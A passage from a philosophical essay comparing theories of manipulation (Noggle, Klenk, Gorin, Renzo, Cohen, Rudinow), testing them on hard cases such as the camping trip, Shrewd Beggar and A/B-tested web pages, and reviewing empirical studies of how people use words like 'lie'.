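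So far the theory covers only trickery. In 2020 Noggle argued that manipulative pressure also works through mistakes, an argument Cohen sets out in detail. When someone pressures Tonya to choose X over Y, an incentive or disincentive may make X her best remaining option. She is then right to choose it, and Noggle does not count this as manipulative pressure. Manipulative pressure leaves Y the better choice, so it can succeed only when she "mistakenly chooses the lesser good" through akrasia, or weakness of will.

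Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, develops this into the Mistake Account. On this account, to manipulate someone is to influence them by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice.

The theory does well on the first half of the test. People usually correct mistakes they notice, so a manipulator who relies on a false belief has good reason to hide what he is doing. Akrasia is different, since people can give in while knowing that they shouldn't. This explains why deception needs secrecy while nagging works in the open. The theory also explains why a teacher who airs the classroom isn't manipulating the pupils, since fresh air makes them less likely to go wrong. Noggle suggests asking whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making. By this standard, graphic pictures that bring home the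 dangers of smoking need not be manipulative.

There is also some evidence that Noggle's account can predict unlisted cases. Michael Cholbi has argued that a manipulator can wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. This is a mistake of the general kind Noggle describes, though it needn't involve a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Cholbi drew on the theory of ego depletion, which says that self-control runs down with use, but large replication studies have since found little or no such effect. A simpler version of his suggestion could still hold without the theory, since people sometimes agree to things because they are too tired to keep refusing.

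### Is "mistake" two things under one name?

Tonya acts on a wrong judgment when she believes a lie about Y, but she fails to act on a right judgment when she gives in to a mild threat. A pluralist can say that these are opposite failures, and that "mistake" is just a new name for "faulty mental state or akratic choice".

Noggle's best answer is that both interfere with the same process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests the theory can also be stated in terms of tracking reasons. For Tonya's choice to reflect her reasons, her beliefs must be accurate, her emotions must fit the situation, her attention must fall on what matters, and she must then do what she judges best. A manipulator can interfere at any of these points, and in each case Tonya acts without good enough reason or for a bad reason.

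This theory can be rewritten as a disjunctive one, because denying "A and B and C" amounts to asserting "not A or not B or not C". The same is true of any theory on which manipulation spoils a process with several requirements. That can't be a decisive objection, because the same reasoning would show that there is no such thing as a broken clock, only clocks with snapped springs, worn gears or missing hands. The requirements in Noggle's theory belong together, which is what matters, because each contributes to choosing well, and people care about choosing well for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

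The claim about akrasia is more vulnerable. Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether the claim will convince people. Cohen objects that a healthy social life requires some willingness to give in to pressure, even when giving in does not seem the best choice. People with this disposition allow that others may have noticed something they haven't, and they don't weigh the downsides of resisting each time. If the disposition is a virtue, giving in may not be a mistake.

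Noggle could answer that this disposition is like trust. A disposition to trust what people say is good, but someone who trusts a liar still ends up with a false belief. Similarly, being easily swayed could be a good trait that a manipulator exploits. This reply works when there is a clear fact about which option was better. It is less convincing when the only thing wrong with the choice is that someone pressed for it.

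Noggle's theory also has difficulty with pressure strong enough to make giving in the better choice. In the earlier model of Tonya's choice, one sulk was bad enough to make X the better option and the other was not. On Noggle's theory, Irving manipulates her with the milder threat but not with the more painful one, because only the milder one depends on her making a mistake. Yet he might have used the same words with the same intention each time. Noggle could say that the more painful threat is closer to coercion, but few people would describe an afternoon's sulk that way. In several of Cohen's counterexamples, the targets also respond sensibly to the situation a manipulator has put them in.

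### Klenk: manipulators don't care whether they reveal reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that theories like Noggle's are wrong to look for the common feature in the person being manipulated. He describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, even though they make no mistake in accepting her arguments.

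A defender of Noggle might say that the voters broke a rule against acting on insincere influence. But that is very nearly a rule against being manipulated, so the theory would be circular. The defender might instead say that the politician broke a rule about honest motives. But that rule applies to the influencer, so a theory about the target's mistakes would need a second part. Klenk objects that anyone can save the theory by adding rules of different kinds, and that each addition makes it look more arbitrary.

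Klenk also thinks Noggle misdescribes what manipulators are trying to do. A school cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants the pupils to eat it. If they choose it for a poor reason, that is a side effect, and the manager would be just as happy if they chose it for a good one. Klenk infers that the distinguishing feature of manipulators is a failure to care about something.

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) turns this into a definition. An influencer acts manipulatively if and only if he

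- aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise their reasons and therefore do what those reasons support. An argument can do this, and so can a photograph or a display of grief. Klenk compares the manipulator to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter, someone who doesn't necessarily want to say anything false but doesn't care whether what he says is true.

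The definition fits the story of Irving and Tonya well. He tried giving her reasons, they didn't work, and he looked for something that would. Whichever of the ten tactics he picks, he picks it because he expects it to work. The definition therefore covers exaggeration, nagging and sulking in the same way, and we don't have to find a mistake in each. It can also count people like Joan as manipulators. Her extravagant presents make her relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Klenk thinks such people may be so focused on getting what they want that they make no effort to persuade.

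Klenk's theory can also be tested on a tactic that is not among Irving's ten, the automated testing of websites. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the one that sells most. Klenk, drawing on the designer Harry Brignull, points out in the Cardiff post that software can run the whole process, so a designer who only wanted a "good" page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. Noggle's 1996 theory has trouble counting this as manipulation, because nobody intended the visitors to make a mistake. Klenk's theory offers the attractive verdict that it may be enough for manipulation that the designer aimed for sales and let the software select whatever produced them, without caring whether the page helped visitors see any reason to buy.

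### Does Klenk's theory cover too much?

A father who sings his baby to sleep wants the baby to fall asleep and doesn't care whether the song reveals any reason to. He therefore manipulates the baby under the definition. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children, and he adds that this is usually permissible, because he doesn't use "manipulation" as a term of criticism. But most people would not call a lullaby manipulation in any sense, so his reply about permissibility doesn't answer the objection. The same problem arises with adults. Someone who pats a discouraged colleague on the shoulder may just want her to feel better, without wondering whether the pat shows her a reason to.

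Klenk considers but rejects the kind of limit that would confine the theory to situations in which people expect others to offer them reasons. He argues that lovers and joking friends can manipulate each other in situations that don't call for reasons. In his theory, the situation affects only whether the manipulation is wrong.

That choice weakens one of the arguments for looking for a common feature. If lullabies and friendly pats are manipulation, then people are far from uniformly suspicious of manipulation. Klenk's theory fits the argument about the word, since it identifies one feature shared by tactics as different as lying and sulking. But Klenk can no longer rely on his moral argument against lists.

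Honest advocates are another difficulty. A lawyer gives a judge a sound argument because it is the best way to win, and she would have used a worse one if it had been more effective. She seems to be in the same position as the politician who exploits voters' concern for the environment. Klenk could say that both manipulate, but then much professional argument would be manipulative even when the arguments are good and everyone knows why the speaker is making them.

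Klenk's treatment of coercion creates a further problem. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he says that coercers care a great deal about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. But emotional blackmail works the same way. Irving needs Tonya to understand that if she does Y, she will face an afternoon of his bad temper. If caring about reasons in this way keeps a robber from being a manipulator, it should keep Irving from being one too. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk allows that coercion may itself be a kind of manipulation, with force or a loss of agency added. This lets Irving count as a manipulator again, but it gives up the contrast between manipulation and coercion from which most theories begin.

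*Interpersonal Manipulation* also contains a more formal version of the theory, which shows how hard it is to keep the "or" out. It has two conditions:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer were to use the method, it would reveal reasons to the target.

An influencer who fails either condition is manipulating. Klenk adds the second because of an imagined case in which Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, can be influenced only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so nobody could fail the first condition, but Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him. The second condition doesn't seem to help, because proofs meet it too. It also wrongly counts a sincere teacher as a manipulator if his muddled diagram reveals nothing to the class, even though he cares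 a great deal about whether his pupils understand. The definition in terms of disregard avoids both problems, since people can use a proof without caring that it reveals reasons, and the muddled teacher does care.

### Gorin and Renzo: manipulation interferes with responding to reasons

Other theorists look for the common feature in how the influence relates to the target's reasons. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". According to Harrison's review of Coons and Weber's collection, Gorin thinks that rational persuasion connects the influencer's motive, the means of influence and the target's reasons, and that manipulation lacks one of these connections.

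This idea underlies the four alternatives in Gorin's definition, but it unifies them less well than Noggle's idea unifies the different kinds of mistake. When a shop plays music to make customers spend more, the fault is in the means, because music isn't a reason to buy anything. When James argues Jacques out of his belief in God in order to inherit his money, Jacques may follow the arguments perfectly, and the fault is in James's motive. A person can respond well to reasons without knowing why someone else pointed them out, so the target can choose well even when the influencer's motive is bad. Gorin therefore needs another explanation of why motive belongs with the other alternatives.

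Renzo explains manipulation by a single feature. On his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, so that they fall short. People can fall short either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. Manipulators interfere by using people's ability to act for reasons, not by bypassing it.

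The sister raises the house sale only late at night, so that grief and exhaustion will sway her brother where reasons should. He is still trying to decide what to do, and she needs him to try, since he has to agree. Renzo can explain why her timing matters and why it might still be manipulative even if selling turned out to be the right decision. A robber's victim, by contrast, responds adequately to the reasons she has once a gun is pointed at her.

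One objection to Renzo's requirement that manipulation use people's agency is that it would apparently exclude subliminal advertising, even if such advertising worked the way people imagine. Renzo might answer that even a planted craving has to pass through a person's deliberation before she buys anything, but the more he relies on this answer, the less his requirement excludes.

Klenk's point about the cafeteria is also a problem for Renzo, because the manager does not put salad at eye level *in order to* make pupils choose for the wrong reason. Renzo could drop the purpose requirement and ask only that the manager knowingly accept this result, though that would bring him closer to Klenk.

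### Which reasons?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general objection that theories of this kind are hard to test until the theorist says which notion of a reason is involved when manipulation interferes with reasons. There are several such notions, including objective and subjective reasons, and moral and prudential ones.

Suppose that life without God is well worth living. Then Jacques has excellent objective reason to stay alive, and James leads him to act against it. But a person's subjective reasons depend on what he believes, and Jacques believes that a godless life would be pointless. Once he becomes an atheist, he responds to his subjective reasons without error. James therefore interferes with Jacques's response to reasons if the reasons are objective, but not if they are subjective.

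Going by what the influencer believes doesn't help much. James would then manipulate Jacques only if he thought that atheists have something to live for. If he shared Jacques's bleak view, he would not be trying to make Jacques fall short of anything. But James's opinion about the meaning of life seems to have little to do with whether he is manipulating his cousin.

Renzo and Noggle can reply that this leaves their theories incomplete, not mistaken, and that nearly every theory of rational choice faces the same question. That is fair, as long as they answer it the same way throughout. If they need objective reasons to deal with Jacques, subjective reasons for a target who lacks information, and moral reasons for a guilt trip, then their accounts again rely on a list, now of different kinds of reasons.

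### Two features that come apart

Noggle and Renzo focus on what goes wrong in the target's response, and Klenk on what the influencer fails to care about. The two faults usually occur together, because influencers who don't care whether they reveal reasons to their targets tend to choose methods that lead the targets into error. But either can occur without the other. The politician who exploits the voters' concern for the environment doesn't care whether she reveals reasons to them, yet nothing goes wrong in how they respond to the reasons she gives.

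Suppose a doctor wants a patient to appreciate how dangerous smoking is. She knows that he always discounts what he hears, so she tells him the risk is twice the real figure. On Klenk's 2022 definition, she may not be acting manipulatively, because she chose the exaggeration thinking it would help him appreciate a reason he really has. On Noggle's 1996 theory, she is acting manipulatively, because she tries to give him a belief she knows is false.

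If the politician and the doctor are both manipulative, then neither of the two leading candidates for a single common feature, the target's mistake and the influencer's indifference, is present in all manipulation. A defender of either theory must reject one of the two verdicts or find a deeper feature that the politician and the doctor share. Someone who accepts both verdicts and can't find such a feature will end up with a new disjunctive definition that lists both candidates.

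## How the rival accounts handle hard cases

Philosophers usually present a hard case as an objection to one theory and seldom test the other theories on it. Testing several theories on the same cases is fairer, because a theory that gets one case right may get another wrong as a result. Seven of the eight cases below appear in Cohen's *An Elusive Concept*. Cohen invented three of them (Salami, Shrewd Beggar and Grumpy) and took others from Barnhill, Gorin and the literature on nudges. The eighth, about a web page, comes from Klenk's post for Cardiff University.

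The disjunctive theory in the test is Rudinow's final definition, which says that a manipulator tries to change someone's goals by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The cluster theory is Cohen's, with its ten criteria. Noggle's theory requires a mistake, and Klenk's requires that the influencer disregard whether the method reveals reasons to the target. "Open" in the table means the theory gives no verdict until someone settles a disputed term or supplies a missing fact.

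| Case | Intended verdict | Disjunction | Cluster | Mistake | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping trip | Manipulation | Open | Yes | No | Open |
| Shrewd Beggar | Manipulation | Open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Salami | Manipulation | Open | Yes | Open | Yes |
| James and Jacques | Manipulation | Open | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Grumpy | Not manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interview clothes | Not manipulation | No | No | No | Yes |
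| Healthy cafeteria | Manipulation | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| Page chosen by A/B testing | Manipulation | No | Open | Open | Open |

### Giving in for good reasons

In Barnhill's case, your partner wants to take the family camping and you don't. During the discussion, your partner asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. You correctly judge that an unwanted camping trip is better than disappointed children, so you agree. Cohen uses the case against Noggle's claim that manipulative pressure works only when people give in against their better judgment, because you know what your partner is doing and giving in is sensible. Like the larger of Irving's two sulks, the cheer actually makes refusing the worse option.

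Noggle's best reply is that the appeal to the children isn't manipulation. In 1996 Noggle set aside influences that change the target's circumstances rather than the target. If your partner had paid a non-refundable deposit on a campsite, you might also have had good reason to give in, and you would probably call your partner high-handed rather than manipulative. But many people would call the appeal to the children manipulative. The difference seems to be that your partner is using your feelings for the children. A theory about mistakes can't draw on that difference, because you make no mistake in either case.

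Noggle's later work also makes the reply harder to give. As Cohen points out, that work counts some changes to people's surroundings as manipulation, including the layout of a cafeteria. Noggle could say that the layout works by distorting attention, while the cheer changes what you stand to lose. That distinction is principled, but it still misclassifies the camping trip.

On Klenk's theory, whether your partner manipulated you depends on why they called out. The cheer shows you that the children like the idea, which was already a reason to go. It also creates a new reason, since they will now be upset if you refuse. Your partner was manipulating you if the aim was just to make it hard to refuse, but not if it was to show you how keen the children were. Your partner may not know which aim they had. Rudinow's final definition covers the case only if a parent's reluctance to disappoint the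 children is a weakness. The cluster theory has the least trouble with the case, because your partner knows what moves you and uses it in a conversation where you expected an argument.

Cohen's Shrewd Beggar is similar, except that nobody changes the target's options much. The beggar watches passers-by for a family who look easy to persuade, then waits until they enter an expensive chocolate shop before approaching the father. The father often gives to charity but prefers organisations to individuals, and a minute earlier, in the street, he would not have stopped. Now he is in no hurry, his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates make a painful contrast with the beggar's need, so he gives. Cohen holds that the beggar manipulates the father, even though the father acts on his own values and does not fall short of any ideal of belief, desire or emotion.

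The contrast between chocolates and hunger is relevant to whether the father should give, and so is his wish to set his children an example. Having a hand in his pocket is not relevant, and the embarrassment he would feel at refusing is barely relevant, if at all. If the relevant considerations move him, he reasons well, but then the beggar seems to have just picked a good moment, as charities do when they ask for coats in winter. If embarrassment moves him, the case looks much more manipulative, but Noggle can say that he gives for a poor reason. Cohen needs a case in which the father reasons well and is still manipulated.

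But a small change to the story helps Cohen. Suppose another beggar happens to be in the shop when the family comes in, and he asks for money in the same words. The father has the same reasons and the same embarrassment, but few people would say that this beggar manipulated him. If the two beggars differ, the difference must lie in the stalking and planning. Noggle's 1996 theory looks at what the influencer is trying to do, so it can allow for this difference, but only if the first beggar was trying to produce a bad response. Klenk can say that the first beggar chose his moment purely because it would work.

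### Arguments that lead where someone wants

In the Salami case, Daphne uses reasonable arguments to lead Gabby to option B, then C and finally D, without ever revealing her plan. Daphne stands to gain a great deal from D. Gabby initially had no preference between D and another option, A, and would have been equally likely to choose either if left alone. In Cohen's view, Daphne manipulates Gabby even though Gabby's reasoning doesn't fail at any single step or overall, since Gabby had nothing against D to begin with.

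This story is harder to tell without a mistake than it looks. Suppose the options keep the same values throughout and each step is a real improvement. Then D is better than C, C is better than B, and B is better than A, so D is better than A. In that case, Gabby was wrong to be indifferent between A and D, and Daphne has corrected her. But if Gabby was right, and A and D are both worth 10 to her, the steps cannot all be improvements. For example, if B is worth 11 and C is worth 12, the step from C to D leaves her 2 worse off.

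Cohen could answer that the options' values change along the way. In his example, D comes to seem a natural move once Gabby is used to C. If C has given her skills or friends that make D more rewarding, she has a good reason to go on. If D merely looks less daunting because it is now only one step away, Noggle can call that a faulty impression. Alternatively, all four options may be equally good. Gabby then loses nothing by moving, but Daphne's arguments can't have shown that any move was an improvement. Cohen's example therefore needs more detail before it counts against Noggle's account.

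Someone might also deny that Daphne manipulates Gabby. A piano teacher leads a pupil by planned steps to pieces the pupil would have refused to attempt at the start, and nobody objects, so leading people by stages is not enough for manipulation. Unlike the teacher, Daphne hides her plan and acts for her own benefit, and both are among Cohen's criteria. Rudinow's definition is less helpful, because it is unclear whether hiding a plan is deception. Cohen thinks it often isn't, since no general norm requires people to disclose their intentions.

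In Gorin's case of James and Jacques, James also uses good arguments, this time to convert his cousin Jacques to atheism, knowing that Jacques will then kill himself and that James will inherit. Gorin told the story to refute the idea that all manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. The refutation seems to succeed, because Jacques follows excellent arguments to their conclusion.

Jacques already believed that life without God is pointless, so if that belief is the mistake, James exploited it rather than induced it. Noggle could say that the decision to die is a further mistake, which James did induce, but whether it is a mistake depends on whether we judge it by Jacques's own beliefs or by the facts.

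Klenk's 2022 definition covers James more easily, because James cares about revealing reasons only as a way to get the money. The formal version in *Interpersonal Manipulation* does worse. Its first condition is that the influencer would have switched methods if the chosen one had not revealed reasons. James passes it because Jacques is a careful thinker, so a bad argument would have failed and James would have had to try something else. He also passes the second, since his arguments do reveal reasons. Klenk does say that manipulators may appeal to reasons when this is the most effective method, but if only good arguments work, the two conditions do not distinguish James from a sincere atheist.

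One could also deny that James manipulates anyone. Bringing about a death for money is wrong whether or not it is manipulation. Suppose instead that Jacques had promised only to resign from the parish council if he ever lost his faith, and that James offered the same arguments because he wanted the seat. Some people would still call this manipulative, but probably fewer. The charge would be weaker again if James began by admitting that he wanted the seat. Our judgment of Gorin's version seems to depend partly on our horror at the suicide and on James's concealment of his motive.

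### A plain lie and a good suit

In the case called Grumpy, a bad-tempered man named Smith tells a stranger "No clue!" rather than confirm the way to the market. Cohen uses the case to argue that not all deception is manipulation. Smith's lie misleads automatically, through the ordinary working of language, and he needs no insight into the stranger's mind to tell it. Cohen adds that if all deception were like this, people might never have formed the idea of manipulation, because "lying" would have covered everything.

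Noggle and Klenk both have to count Smith as a manipulator. Noggle does so willingly, since he models manipulation on lying. He could also point out that Smith wants the stranger to go away without asking another question, and that the lie achieves this, which is still a form of control, though a very slight one.

The reply would be more convincing if the size of the effect were what made people hesitate to say "manipulated". Suppose Smith notices the stranger's shopping list and says, "You'll want the supermarket, the market has nothing fresh today." The effect is much the same, since the stranger leaves with a false belief. But Smith has fitted the lie to the stranger, and "manipulated" sounds less odd. Cohen's criterion of getting into the target's head predicts this difference. Rudinow's definition predicts it too, because Smith has now changed where the stranger wants to go. That explanation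 is shakier, because the lie about the closed road to Pinsk also changed people's destination, and its victims would still say that someone had duped them.

Clothes raise the reverse problem, because they influence people without any lie. A candidate who dresses smartly for an interview hopes to make a good impression, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one day's outfit is little evidence of what someone is like from day to day. Critics use the case against theories on which all non-rational influence is manipulation. In a passage Cohen quotes, Noggle concedes that it isn't clear whether dressing for an interview or staging a house for sale is manipulation. Cohen replies that the interviewer falls at least as far short of ideal reasoning as customers who take the salad in front of them, a case Noggle does count as manipulation.

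Noggle has a better answer than the concession suggests. Interviewers know that candidates dress up, so they can infer from a suit that the candidate understands the convention and took some trouble, which is true and slightly relevant. An interviewer who concludes that the candidate is also punctual and honest has made a mistake, but the candidate need not have been aiming at it. Staging a house can be different, because undersized furniture chosen to make the rooms look bigger gives buyers a false belief. Fresh flowers do little to mislead them. The Mistake Account can explain why the furniture is manipulative and the flowers are not.

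Klenk has more difficulty, since most candidates wear a suit simply because suits work. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk allows that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits need not be manipulative, even without caring about its readers' lives. But the marketer must have chosen the poster because it informs them. A marketer who chose it only because honest posters sell best would be manipulative, like the candidate. Klenk can call both harmless manipulators, since he uses the word neutrally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this kind of answer only replaces the original question with another, because we would then want to know how harmless manipulation differs from the harmful kind.

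### The salad at eye level

Klenk uses the school cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level to show that manipulators need not intend anyone to make a mistake. Cohen uses the same kind of layout to argue that the target need not make one. Noggle holds that the food's position is irrelevant to the choice, and that making it more salient is a form of trickery. Cohen answers that creatures with limited attention have to rely on what is in front of them, and that on a short lunch break it can be rational to take the first acceptable thing.

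Both can be right, about different pupils. Suppose a pupil would get 6 points of enjoyment from the salad and 7 from pasta at the far end of the counter, but looking for the pasta would take time worth 2 points. The salad is the better choice, by 6 to 5. A pupil who would get 10 points from the pasta makes a mistake by taking the salad, because the pasta would still be worth 8 after the search. The manager has treated both pupils the same way, so a theory based on what happens in the target's mind gives two verdicts on the same act. A theory based on an intended mistake gives no verdict, because the manager doesn't care which pupil is which.

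The simplest reason to deny that the canteen's arrangement is manipulation is that some dish has to go at eye level, but the story of the man who bumps his rival off the train shows why that isn't enough. A more promising reason is that the arrangement is in plain view, every dish is within reach, and people expect canteens to decide where the food goes. These features make the case a poor example of manipulation on several of Cohen's criteria, which may be why people disagree about it.

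### When nobody meant to manipulate

In all the earlier cases, the influencer was trying to get someone to do something. The designer in the Cardiff University post only wanted a "good" website, and automated A/B testing installed a page that exploits its visitors. Klenk expects many people to find this manipulative, although nobody had the bad intention that theories like Noggle's require.

Rudinow's definition implies that nobody attempted to manipulate the visitors, because nobody was trying to deceive them or supposed that they had a weakness. Noggle's 1996 theory has the same implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, his 2025 theory treats manipulation as influence that "operates by inducing a mistake". Read literally, that phrase doesn't mention intention, and a page can induce mistakes regardless of who designed it.

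Someone who thinks that manipulation requires intention can also distinguish the page from the people behind it. A visitor who falls into the cellar through a rotten floorboard hasn't been trapped by anyone, even though a trapdoor would have had the same effect. Likewise, people may call the page manipulative because it works as manipulators' pages do, though nobody has manipulated anyone. If the company reads the complaints and keeps the page, then somebody does intend the effect. This reply covers many real cases, but not that of a company that takes care never to look. Klenk's theory is strongest in that case, because the company has the indifference that the theory requires.

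Klenk's own version of the example fits his theory less well. His 2022 definition requires a manipulator to aim at getting people to do something. A company that sets the software to maximise sales has such an aim, but a designer who only wants the site to be "good" may not. To count the designer as a manipulator, Klenk would have to drop the aim requirement and keep only carelessness, but then anyone who publishes a confusing web page could count as a manipulator.

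Klenk's definition also has trouble with carelessness that turns out well. Suppose one shop tests a page that hides a fee against a page that shows it. The first page sells to 4% of visitors and the second to 3%, so the software installs the first. In another shop the figures are reversed, and the software installs the honest page. Both companies disregarded the same thing, so on Klenk's definition both manipulate their customers, though the second company's customers saw only plain prices. Klenk could compare the companies to two drunk drivers, only one of whom hits somebody. But we call the lucky driver reckless without saying that he ran anyone over. Without the requirement of intention, the Mistake Account correctly counts only the first company as manipulating its customers.

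Klenk suggests that investigators could assess negligence by modelling what the influencer would have chosen if things had been different. This involves guesswork when the influencer is a person, but the method suits software unusually well. Engineers can add a version that sells well but tells visitors nothing useful, run a testing program's selection again and see whether the program keeps it.

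The cluster theory has no necessary criterion, so it can count the page as manipulation on the strength of the criteria the page does meet. The page exploits a vulnerability, interferes with rational control, hides something, leaves visitors worse off and benefits the company. But Cohen begins *An Elusive Concept* by describing manipulations as actions aimed at influencing people in the direction the manipulator desires, and calls this more or less uncontroversial. If he means this strictly, such an aim is necessary for manipulation, and a page that nobody aimed at anything is excluded however many criteria it meets.

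### Do the plural accounts win fairly?

Across the eight cases, the cluster theory matches the intended verdict in six and contradicts it in none. Klenk's theory matches it in four and contradicts it in two, Rudinow's matches it in two and contradicts it in one, and Noggle's matches it in one and contradicts it in three. Part of the cluster theory's lead comes from the choice of cases, since its defender wrote three of them to challenge rival theories. In the other five, the cluster theory matches the intended verdict three times and Klenk's theory twice.

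A more serious worry is that the account that matches the most verdicts might have fitted a different set just as easily. Eight cases with two possible verdicts each make 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. A theory with no adjustable parts allows only one of these, so it would be impressive if that one were right. A disjunctive account that can add a disjunct after every case allows all 256, so matching any one of them is no evidence for it.

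Adjustable weights can be just as permissive. If each of the eight cases met a criterion that none of the others met, we could include exactly the cases we wanted by giving their unique criteria large weights and everything else almost none. Real cases overlap more than this, and if every criterion counts in favour of manipulation, no weights can include one case and exclude another that meets all the same criteria and more. These limits still leave a great deal of freedom.

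Accommodating a case is different from explaining it. A theory accommodates a case if someone can adjust the theory, or interpret its terms, so that it gives the right verdict. It explains the case if the verdict follows from what the theory already contained, and if the theory also shows which changes to the case would change the verdict.

Rudinow's definition could cover the camping trip if we added a third alternative, "or by arranging things so that the target has good reason to give in". But a shop that cuts its prices also gives people good reason to do what it wants, so the addition would need an exception, and the theory provides no basis for writing one. Stretching "weakness" to include love of one's children, or openness to good arguments, would change the definition in the same way, but less openly. The definition handles Grumpy better. Rudinow had added the condition about changing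 people's goals in 1978, long before Cohen published the case, in response to a different example of a liar. The definition also implies a definite answer about the web page, though that answer may well be wrong.

The cluster theory explains more than its critics might expect. It predicts that the beggar who stalks the family is more manipulative than the one who happens to be in the shop, and that James is less manipulative if he reveals what he stands to gain. It also predicts that wearing a suit is more manipulative when a stranger does it to sell insurance at a lonely pensioner's door, because the visit is less expected and the pensioner more vulnerable. A bare list of mechanisms does not explain most of these differences. Klenk can explain the difference between the two beggars, but he has a harder time explaining why James's admission should matter, since James cares no more about revealing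 reasons after making it.

However, a cluster theory accommodates the yes-or-no verdicts on these two cases without explaining them. By a rough count, the cafeteria layout meets three of Cohen's criteria: the manager means to steer the pupils like a mechanism, the layout partly bypasses their rational control, and most of them don't notice. Smith's lie also meets about three, since it hides the truth, serves Smith and is not what the stranger expected. Anyone who counts the cafeteria layout as manipulation but not Smith's lie must give the first three criteria more weight than the others, or appeal directly to how the cases look. The theory permits either move but didn't require it in advance.

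The unified theories are more open to counterexamples. Noggle's theory implies that Smith is a manipulator and that the partner who rallies the children is not, and critics can object to both verdicts. Its correct verdicts, such as those on the flowers and the undersized furniture, also count more in its favour. The cases it leaves unsettled, such as that of Jacques, mostly depend on what counts as a good response. Klenk's theory gives no verdict when nobody knows what the influencer cared about, and the cluster theory gives none when a case lies near the middle of the range.

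Another of Cohen's cases, aimed at Gorin rather than at Noggle or Klenk, makes the contrast clearer. Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree until the job market improves, and he does so because it is excellent advice. He intends to do the same, but he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. He therefore keeps a straight face and an unenthusiastic voice so that she won't guess his plans and reject the advice. Cohen thinks Michael is acting manipulatively.

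Noggle's theory implies that Michael isn't manipulating Rachel, because he is protecting her from a mistake. Klenk's seems to imply the same, since Michael chose the flat voice to help her take in the reasons. The cluster theory doesn't settle the case, because Michael has worked out what Rachel is thinking and is hiding something from her, but he is acting for her sake and she would probably welcome the result. Many people would call him tactful. If they are right, the unified theories handle this case correctly and Cohen's own judgment of it is mistaken.

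Cohen accepts that such disagreements can be legitimate. If D'Ambrosio is right that people use the word "manipulation" for several concepts, some of the people who disagree may be answering different questions. Either way, the "intended verdict" column records what a few philosophers think about stories that they or their colleagues wrote, so a theory's score against it can be no more reliable than their sense of how other people use the word.

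## What evidence about ordinary usage shows

Psychologists and linguists have studied how people use "fruit", "vehicle" and "lie" by asking many people about many cases, and their methods show how to test whether a concept is a cluster. There is much less evidence about how people use "manipulation".

### Testing for family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's idea on everyday categories. They asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of ordinary items, with a minute and a half for each. The 120 items came from six categories, with twenty in each: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each of an item's attributes scored one point for every item in the category that had it. If 14 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, for example, a car got 14 points for its wheels. An item's family resemblance score was the total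 for all its attributes.

Four of the six categories had a single attribute shared by every member, and the other two had none. Some of these shared attributes did little to distinguish the category, since people eat all fruit but also eat bread. The scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.94) with people's ratings of how good an example each item was. Cohen makes the same kind of prediction in claiming that an influence is more typical of manipulation the more criteria it meets.

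In Rosch and Mervis's study, the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. The researchers think this explains why their students were sure that each category had many common attributes, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. People who hear "vehicle" think of cars and trucks, which are alike. This weakens the argument that a single word for trickery and pressure must reflect a common core. Someone who hears "manipulation" may likewise think of con men and gaslighters, notice how much they have in common, and overlook less typical cases such as nagging.

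However, a ninety-second list is a poor way to find a definition. Nobody given ninety seconds to describe chess would come up with Suits's definition of a game. Rosch and Mervis also ran an experiment with pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. The members of each category shared many attributes, but their other attributes still predicted which ones people found most typical. The members of a category can therefore have features in common even though some are better examples than others. If people find some cases of manipulation more typical than others, that does not refute Noggle or Klenk.

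### Eight stories about lying

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay used a method better suited to disputes about definitions. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. Readers judged whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree, which gave a score from 1 (clearly not a lie) to 7 (clearly a lie).

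Coleman and Kay's study of the word "lie" included 19 pairs of stories in which one story had every feature of the other and at least one more. In all 19 pairs, most readers gave the higher score to the story with more features. The speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, then actual falsity. Hellog's Japanese blog post *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016) reports the paper's conclusion.

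Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, repeated the study online with Indonesian versions of the stories and analysed 102 people's answers.

| What the character does | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies eating a cake he has eaten | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| Politely praises a dismal dinner | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
| Hides his destination by naming a shop on the way, not knowing it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
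| Mixes up two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
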